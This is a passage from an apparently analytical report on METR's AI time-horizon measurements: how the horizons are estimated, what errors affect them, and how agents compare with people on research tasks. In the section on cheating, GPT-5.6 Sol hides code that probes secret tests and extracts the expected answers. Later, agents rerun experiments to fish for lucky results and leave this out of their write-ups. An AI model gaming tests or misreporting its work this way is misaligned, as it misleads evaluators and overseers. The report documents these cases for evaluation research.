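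When so few tasks determine the result, METR's checks on each run matter more. METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then uses a larger test set, with more than a thousand runs in all. In theory this takes about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards METR searches the runs for reward hacking, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious cases before settling the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A mistaken decision about two long tasks could double the best model's horizon in the simplified example above, whereas it would once have made little difference.

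METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on 8 May. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true value could be below 16. On the same day, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap from 8.5 to 55 hours. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so the evidence that Mythos was ahead is stronger than this overlap suggests. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the suite had too few difficult tasks to distinguish a modest lead from a large one. The best estimates put Mythos's horizon at least a third longer than Opus's.

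METR's results also don't cover every strong model. In the summer of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A model's absence from the graph therefore doesn't show that it fell short of the trend.

### TH2 and the newest horizons

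Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, TH2 contains tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Few of its tasks have times from baseliners, so most of the human times are estimates.

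The strongest models now have horizons of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of that length. A 40-hour week would be a little over three times Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours. That difference reflects both better models and a different task suite. The much smaller change of suite from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model was the same.

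Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The central estimate implies tenfold growth in a year, and the interval implies a range from about 5.5-fold to more than 50-fold.

The new estimate is a doubling time of about 110 days. This falls between TH1.1's estimates of 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards, and the new estimate's interval includes both. The results therefore support the view that horizons are growing much faster than the seven-month doubling time in the first study implied, but they can't settle whether growth is still accelerating. They also give no sign that growth slowed once METR measured it with longer tasks. If the earlier gains had come mainly from agents mastering a fixed set of familiar tasks, a suite with new and longer tasks would have been likelier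 to show a slowdown.

This is good evidence of rapid progress on long tasks with checkable answers. The week-long horizon is less certain, because it depends more directly on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

### Tasks without fast feedback

An agent that writes a program can usually run it, see an error and try again. It gets much less feedback when it chooses a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Developers face the same difficulty in training models. They have made large gains in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but according to Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

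Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind because they matter for automating AI research. In one, the agent had to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's researchers scored its design. To do this well, an agent has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a test of it could go wrong. An evaluation might run without errors and still not measure anything METR wants to know about. METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

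The newest models had nevertheless improved. METR rated the designs of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated the best designs "clearly below the bar". This rating is compatible with the finding that no design was useful if the bar is slightly lower than what METR's employees would want to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No test program can determine how good a philosophical argument is, so this task, too, depends on human judgment.

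Such results are difficult to turn into a horizon. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but it has no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. METR could set a pass mark and fit a success curve, but the horizon would then depend heavily on how demanding the judges were. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

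The gap affects what a week-long horizon means. A week of research usually includes some programming with a clear goal and some decisions about which goal to pursue. An agent could have a week-long horizon on the programming and still need a person to make the decisions. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees assign.

### The price of longer tasks

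METR could reduce the uncertainty by timing more people on longer tasks, but the cost rises quickly. Timing people for 2,529 hours in the first study cost more than $150,000, or about $59 an hour. If half of all attempts failed, METR would need six attempts to get three successes on a 40-hour task. If the failed attempts also lasted 40 hours, all six would take 240 hours and cost about $14,000 at the same rate. Thirty such tasks would cost over $400,000, nearly three times as much as all the timing in the first study.

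Besides the expense, it would be hard to find qualified people willing to spend a week on a test, since many baseliners in the first study gave up within eight hours. Longer tasks also take more work to write and check. When Opus 4.6 held the record, foxphilip argued in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the growing cost of building and validating long tasks would soon leave METR unable to estimate the best models' horizons.

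METR can instead estimate how long the tasks take humans. This did little harm in the first study, because models nearly always failed the tasks with estimated times. That had changed by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 could solve most of the longest software tasks at least occasionally. If METR's estimates for tasks near a model's horizon are double what they should be, the measured horizon will be about double what it should be too.

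The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors. If every human time were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would not change. Errors in only the long tasks' times would be more worrying. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in about 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. If the times for the longest tasks were double the true values, Opus's true horizon would be six hours and there would have been 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, which is only about 15% longer.

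*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, also supports this. Varying the treatment of uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in each case, though the horizons themselves were less stable.

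## Reanalyses of the same data

METR publishes its run results and the human times for its tasks, so other researchers can analyze the same data in different ways. Several did so in 2026, as did METR's own staff. Their work shows how much a horizon depends on the formula and on the treatment of human times. It shows less about whether METR chose the right tasks, because every reanalysis uses the same tasks. METR's two public data sets, for TH1 and TH1.1, are also not independent tests of each other, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

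### Curves that were too flat

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models' 50% horizons too long. The correction shortened them by up to 20%. Alexander Barry explained the mistake on 20 March in a note for METR. The software should have looked for the horizon and slope that made an agent's passes and fails most likely. Instead, it maximized this quantity:

10 × log-likelihood − slope²

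The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the actual results. The second term is a penalty, called regularization, that pulled slopes toward zero, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

Flattening the curve lengthens a strong model's estimated horizon and shortens a weak model's. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve has to reach 50% at a longer task length to match the model's overall pass rate. The reverse holds for a weak model, because most tasks are longer than its horizon. The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was. METR's January figures for TH1.1, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

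Another, larger cause of flat curves is that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts as much as ten failures at the horizon. Agents do sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the fit accommodates these failures with a flatter curve that predicts lower success rates on easy tasks.

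Barry tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The formula for the success curve implies that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the upper limit of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrained the right-hand side of its curve.

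Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, to allow for occasional mistakes on trivial tasks. Some used curves that approach 100% more slowly, and one came from survival analysis. Others used no formula and averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's fit, they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

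To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently added more noise than information. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a little over eight hours by Barry's figures.

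A shared slope also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so one can't double while the other stays the same. Opus 4.5 appeared to show that pattern relative to GPT-5, but since the shared slope predicts results on new tasks better, the lack of change in the other horizon was probably largely noise.

METR had already warned against reading much into the 80% figures. It fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that improves on tasks it passes 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In METR's January 2026 note, the author thought it would be better to use a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, that could never rise as tasks get longer. METR had not used one partly because the 80% horizon was an afterthought and partly because it wanted methods that people could easily understand.

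### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats each human time as exact. Barry estimated the errors in these times by comparing different people's times for the same task. Where METR had also estimated a task's time in advance, Barry compared that estimate with the time people actually took. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore plausibly take a person two hours or 32.

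Timing more people on each task improves the estimate of its length. On Barry's figures, the geometric mean of three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. But many tasks have no successful attempts to average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of TH1.1's tasks have no usable timed attempts. The share is much higher among the longest tasks.

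Random errors in the listed task times bias the horizon estimates. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so an agent that solves them appears to handle longer tasks than it does. The 80% horizon, by contrast, tends to come out too low. If METR lists a ten-hour task at one hour and the agent fails it, the failure lowers the agent's measured success rate on fairly short tasks, where the 80% horizon lies.

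As a simple check, Barry capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Shorter human times were bound to lower the horizons somewhat, but some models' horizons stayed above eight hours. Gross overestimates of human times on the longest tasks therefore can't be the main reason for these models' long horizons.

The second check used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the noise in the human times could not be removed, Barry added more. For each of several noise levels, Barry created 200 altered data sets, fitted the usual curve to each and recorded how the horizon changed. Barry then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Three other fitting methods gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of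 curve mattered much less once Barry had allowed for noise.

The correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase. Barry roughly estimates a 30% reduction for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so the correction makes growth look slower. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, horizons have doubled about 7 times since the first GPT-4 instead of 7.7, or once every five months instead of every four and a half.

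METR also discards failed human attempts, which adds to the problem of random errors. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 accounted for both problems and for the uncertainty about tasks that nobody completed. It carried these uncertainties through to the horizons and then to the doubling time.

Confidence intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. They were already wide because the horizons depend so much on which tasks are chosen, and random errors in individual tasks add relatively little uncertainty.

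An error that affects every task in the same direction distorts horizons much more. If METR's baseliners were all faster, or all slower, than typical professionals by the usual difference between people, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Barry's estimate of the variation between attempts implies a similar factor, about 2.2.

Counting failed human attempts raised the estimated task lengths and increased models' horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's correction for noise lowers them. If that range applied to Opus 4.6, the two corrections together would put its horizon at roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below METR's 12. Multiplying results from separate analyses is crude, but it gives a reason not to assume that METR's headline figures are too high.

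The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler noted that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that the public data could not rule out. If so, the measured times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend suggests. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

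### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and fitted new curves to the results of 26 models on TH1.1's 228 tasks.

Their simpler version replaces the logarithm of human time with a function f that the data determine:

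log odds of success = ability − slope × f(log human time)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It can curve, but it never decreases as tasks get longer. All models share the same f and slope and differ only in ability. Barry had also tried splines, fitting a separate one for each model, but they predicted no better than the logistic curve with a shared slope. With a single shared spline, the results of all 26 models help determine its shape.

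Their second version uses item response theory more fully. Each task has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than expected from the time humans take, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The model also accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts by one agent at one task, which usually have the same result. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the agent either passed every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Running the same agent on the same task again therefore adds much less information than running it on a new task.

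The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's chart, however, each is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, which would take nearly two years at a doubling time of seven months.

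The flat stretch may come partly from overhead in METR's timings of short tasks, since time spent reading instructions or submitting answers blurs the differences between the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, so their analysis can't separate the effect of this overhead from a real property of the tasks.

Their evidence for the new curves is good. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results for each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions of the new curve did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 scores, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's original method on 11. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new horizon estimates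 fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to doubt recent horizons, but it does affect the earlier part of the trend. Some of the growth in horizons during the GPT-4 generation occurred because models were in a range where small gains in ability increased the human time of the tasks they could complete by a large factor.

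Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into hours. After they rescaled and shifted the abilities to match METR's scale, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996). A model's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's straight-line formula seems to have tracked ability well while giving inaccurate hours for some models. This supports using METR's chart to compare models but weakens the case for reading each point literally as a task length.

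The same problem could return with longer tasks. TH1.1's tasks end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it rises slowly between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could turn a 30-hour horizon into a 100-hour one, and if it rises steeply, real progress would look like a plateau. METR's newest horizons, of about a working week, are in this range. Few of the tasks used to estimate them have measured human times, which makes either pattern harder to detect.

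### Tasks of equal length

Tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty, even where average difficulty rises steadily with length. How this variation affects the 80% horizon depends on what "80% success" means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the typical horizon, the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for that length, from the marginal horizon, the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length.

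Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, which is odds of four to one. A third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier, with odds 16 times better, and a third are harder, with odds 16 times worse. The agent's chances are about 98% on the easy tasks, 80% on the typical ones and 20% on the hard ones, for an average of 66%. Its chance is 60 percentage points lower on hard tasks than on typical ones but only 18 points higher on easy ones, because no chance can exceed 100%. One hour is the agent's typical 80% horizon, but since the average is below 80%, its marginal 80% horizon is shorter. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are equal.

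The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone giving an agent an arbitrary task. Moss estimated it at 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with a typical horizon of 21 minutes and METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstated what models could do by roughly a factor of ten.

METR researchers disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Its published figure is therefore closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. Moss accepted that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but doubted that it was properly marginal either.

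A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's lower figures came from tasks whose human times were estimated. If METR estimates that a ten-hour task takes one hour, it looks like an extremely difficult one-hour task. Moss's model treated such errors as real differences in difficulty, which made the spread in difficulty look larger and the marginal horizon shorter.

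The claim that METR's 80% figures are ten times too high therefore isn't well supported, but the 80% horizon clearly depends heavily on how it is calculated. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the commenters compared a typical horizon of about 110 minutes, a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, and METR's figure of 42 minutes. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, by contrast, was close to METR's.

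### How few tasks decide an estimate

An agent's horizon depends mostly on tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and there may be very few of these. The best horizons rose from about one hour to more than four in 2025, but according to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours, of which there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. Failing those six helped pull its horizon down to 59 minutes.

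TH1.1 has even fewer tasks at the top of its range. The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction, though METR's published intervals include this uncertainty.

A few faulty tasks can have a similar effect. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it examined failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Removing these tasks, 4% of the total, raised the model's horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose just as much, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR noted that this procedure biases the estimate upwards, because it looked for faults only where the agent had failed.

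In the post, shash42 also objected that the logistic formula more or less guarantees an exponential trend. Using only each model's overall pass rate and a fixed slope, shash42 could reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks the model had passed. A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same trend, and showed this with a straight line. A reader who estimated success rates from nearby tasks alone also got a similar trend, with wider intervals. After these replies, shash42 was inclined to agree that the logistic curve was not responsible for the trend.

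The METR employee's explanation was that raw scores have risen fairly steadily on tasks whose lengths are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, so the exponential growth comes from the human times. Another commenter found this uncomfortable. Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of the suite, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet Opus's horizon on TH1 was twice as long as GPT-5's and three times o3's. Whether such a gap is meaningful depends on whether human time is a sound measure of difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian examined.

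Human time also predicts success less well without the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter found that it then explained about half of the variation between tasks, instead of 83%, although success fell with length at almost the same rate. One of METR's researchers pointed out that a narrower range of lengths always weakens such a correlation. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, human time couldn't explain any of the variation.

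### Training on similar tasks

METR's tasks cover subjects that AI companies concentrate on. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and shash42 argued that a company could lengthen its model's horizon just by training it on more cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. Companies have commercial reasons to train for such work anyway, so the chart may measure exactly what they are working on. In the post, shash42 did not accuse them of doing this training to score better on METR's chart.

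Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, made a stronger version of this charge in a discussion at the AI newsletter Transformer. METR has found similar growth on other benchmarks, but Witkin discounts this because companies "are aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". Many of the human completion times for those benchmarks are also guesses, so the same errors could affect every trend.

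The best available check on whether models learned the public tasks in training is to recalculate their horizons using only METR's private tasks. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. If models had learned these tasks, removing them should lower the models' horizons. Barry found that the 50% horizon changed by only 5–10% for most models, sometimes upwards. The 80% horizons changed more, and those of most recent models fell somewhat.

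Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a 50% horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, 40% below the usual 11 hours 59 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% on the RE-Bench task of repairing a language model with scrambled embeddings, and from 0% to 100% on another RE-Bench task.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. RE-Bench tasks ask for the best possible result on some measure, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at such problems elsewhere too. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Applying the noise correction to the private tasks alone lowers the estimate further, to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, around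 the lower end of METR's interval for the model (5.3 hours).

These results are fairly good evidence against widespread memorization. They don't rule out the broader concern that models may do well because they were trained on similar problems, which would help as much with private tasks as with public ones. Such training isn't cheating, and any improvement it produces in cybersecurity contests is real. But it can make the horizon a less reliable sign of progress in work for which companies train their models less.

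### When agents cheat

METR counts runs with reward hacking as failures. It reported that counting them as passes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but did not consider the difference important for its conclusions about risk.

By June 2026 the choice could determine the result. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

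| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would be more than 16 months of progress. The interval for the middle row extends past five years of full-time work.

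Each of the three ways of treating the cheating attempts can distort the estimate. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it may have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as passes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, which fits the lowest figure much better than the highest.

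METR thinks that how much a model cheats can also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A clearer prohibition on cheating might therefore change a model's measured horizon without changing its ability.

### The size of each error

The table shows how the published figures would change under each correction or alternative. The rows come from different models and partly overlap, so the effects can't be added together.

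| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Regularization mistake, corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Uneven difficulty along the time scale | Large for some models at 2–15 minutes, small for the strongest | Not given separately |
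| Differences between tasks of equal length | None in Moss's model | Disputed: 5 to 110 minutes for one model |
| Random errors in human times | About 30% lower for the best models (0–60%) | About 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Errors in the same direction in all human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | Not given separately |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | Not given separately |
| Including public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | Lower for most recent models |
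| Seven faulty tasks in TH1 | 28% higher for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not given |
| Counting reward hacks as passes | 42% higher for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at least 24 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given |

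## People and agents given equal time

Many errors in a task horizon arise because METR has to know how long each task takes a person. A fixed-budget test avoids this problem because people and agents get the same number of hours and neither has to finish the task. Plotting each group's scores at several budgets shows how much it gains from extra time.

### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench, the best-known test of this kind, in November 2024. It has seven problems, and before publication 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. Each problem comes with a starting solution that leaves a lot of room for improvement, such as a slow program.

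Raw scores on different problems have different units, so METR put them on a common scale:

normalized score = (score reached − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The reference score comes from a strong solution that a human expert wrote in advance. Someone who improves nothing gets 0, someone who matches the expert gets 1, and higher scores are possible. If the starting program took 100 seconds and the expert's took 40, a program that took 70 seconds would score 0.5.

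With two hours each, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is less impressive than it sounds. People need time to read the code and set up their first experiment, so their early scores are close to zero, and even a low score can be several times higher. The later reversal, when people overtake the agents, is harder to explain by the choice of scale.

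### Dividing the budget

The human score at 32 hours is the expected best of four eight-hour attempts, and nobody spent 32 hours on a single attempt. An agent's 32 hours can go into one long run or many short ones, of which only the best counts.

For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind ran the model 24 times on each of five RE-Bench problems, with a limit of two hours per run. To estimate what the model can achieve in 32 hours, the company then repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs at random and recorded the best score in each draw.

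The division can decide who wins. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of matching the expert's solution in a two-hour run, 15% in an eight-hour run and 20% in a 32-hour run. A person has a 5% chance within two hours and 30% within eight. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. These invented numbers give the following results:

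| Total budget | People, up to eight hours per attempt | Agent, one long run | Agent, best of several two-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 15% | 34% |
| 32 hours | 76% | 20% | 81% |

People overtake an agent that makes one long run somewhere between two and eight hours, but an agent that makes two-hour runs is still ahead at 32 hours. A statement that people overtake agents after eight hours is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the agents spent their time.

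The calculation overestimates the agent's success because it assumes that attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by one agent at one task usually have the same result. Best-of-many scores depend on variety, and models can stop producing varied attempts. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed training methods, which a system then tested automatically. In only ten rounds, an evolutionary search, which builds on the most successful ideas, found a way to train a small language model in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. However, the models tended to stop finding improvements early. Reinforcement learning raised the quality of the average idea without improving the best one, because the models converged on simple ideas.

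Using the best of several attempts also requires knowing which one is best. On most RE-Bench problems the agent can see its score as it works. One problem, the Scaling Law Experiment, hides the score, so Google DeepMind used the average there instead of the maximum. A lot of ordinary work is more like this problem. For example, a manager who receives 16 unscored reports has to read all of them to find the best.

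### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) showed a similar crossover, over a longer period. It tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers broke the papers down into 8,316 requirements, and a submission's score was the weighted share it met. For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers.

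OpenAI's o1 took an early lead, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still trying to understand the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

The comparison favored the people in two ways. People made three attempts at each paper, and only the best one continued after a week, while o1's score was an average over three runs. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the study compared people using AI with AI alone. Neither advantage explains why o1's own curve was so flat.

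The scaffold explains part of it. Most of the models often stopped well before their 12-hour limit, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a scaffold that kept agents from stopping early and told them to work piece by piece. This raised o1's average score on all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Tripling o1's time to 36 hours then raised its score only to 26.0%.

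### Where current models stand

Later models have done much better on RE-Bench. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Google's previous models on two of the five problems. Its overall score was still well below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, a demanding standard meant to give early warning that a model might be able to automate the work of an entire research team.

METR has more recent results for the five RE-Bench problems in its own suite, where the pass mark is the average human score after about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five every time. On the other four, Opus 4.6 improved sharply:

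| Problem | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 to answer questions | 0% | 100% |
| Building a scaffold for programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

By February 2026, people had lost their narrow lead at eight hours on these problems. The pass rates don't show whether Opus 4.6 would also beat the best of four people, the comparison made at 32 hours.

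Agents also do well in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models work on a version of it for up to nine days without internet access. The starting method needed 3,290 training steps and the human record was 2,600, so an agent that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

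METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks that included a constrained version of this competition. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR rated that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work with checkable results, largely because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on the same task.

Agents are much weaker when they have to come up with a new method. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics chip for 125 days, to invent a better way of training a language model that had already learned from general text. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

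When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline. On a generous reading that did not adjust for its slower training, the share was 35%. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When they made little progress, both agents also misused best-of-many by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

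The remedy is to test the winner again on something that wasn't used to choose it. Anthropic had agents develop training methods to reduce failures such as deception, and the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit of the model's behavior. A method that had won by luck would probably have failed these further tests.

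Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not match its results either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

I think this is strong evidence that the agents couldn't reliably do such research, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical researcher. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most researchers with the same computing budget would probably not have found anything as good. The agents were therefore compared with the best of many human attempts.

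*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

### What an equal hour means

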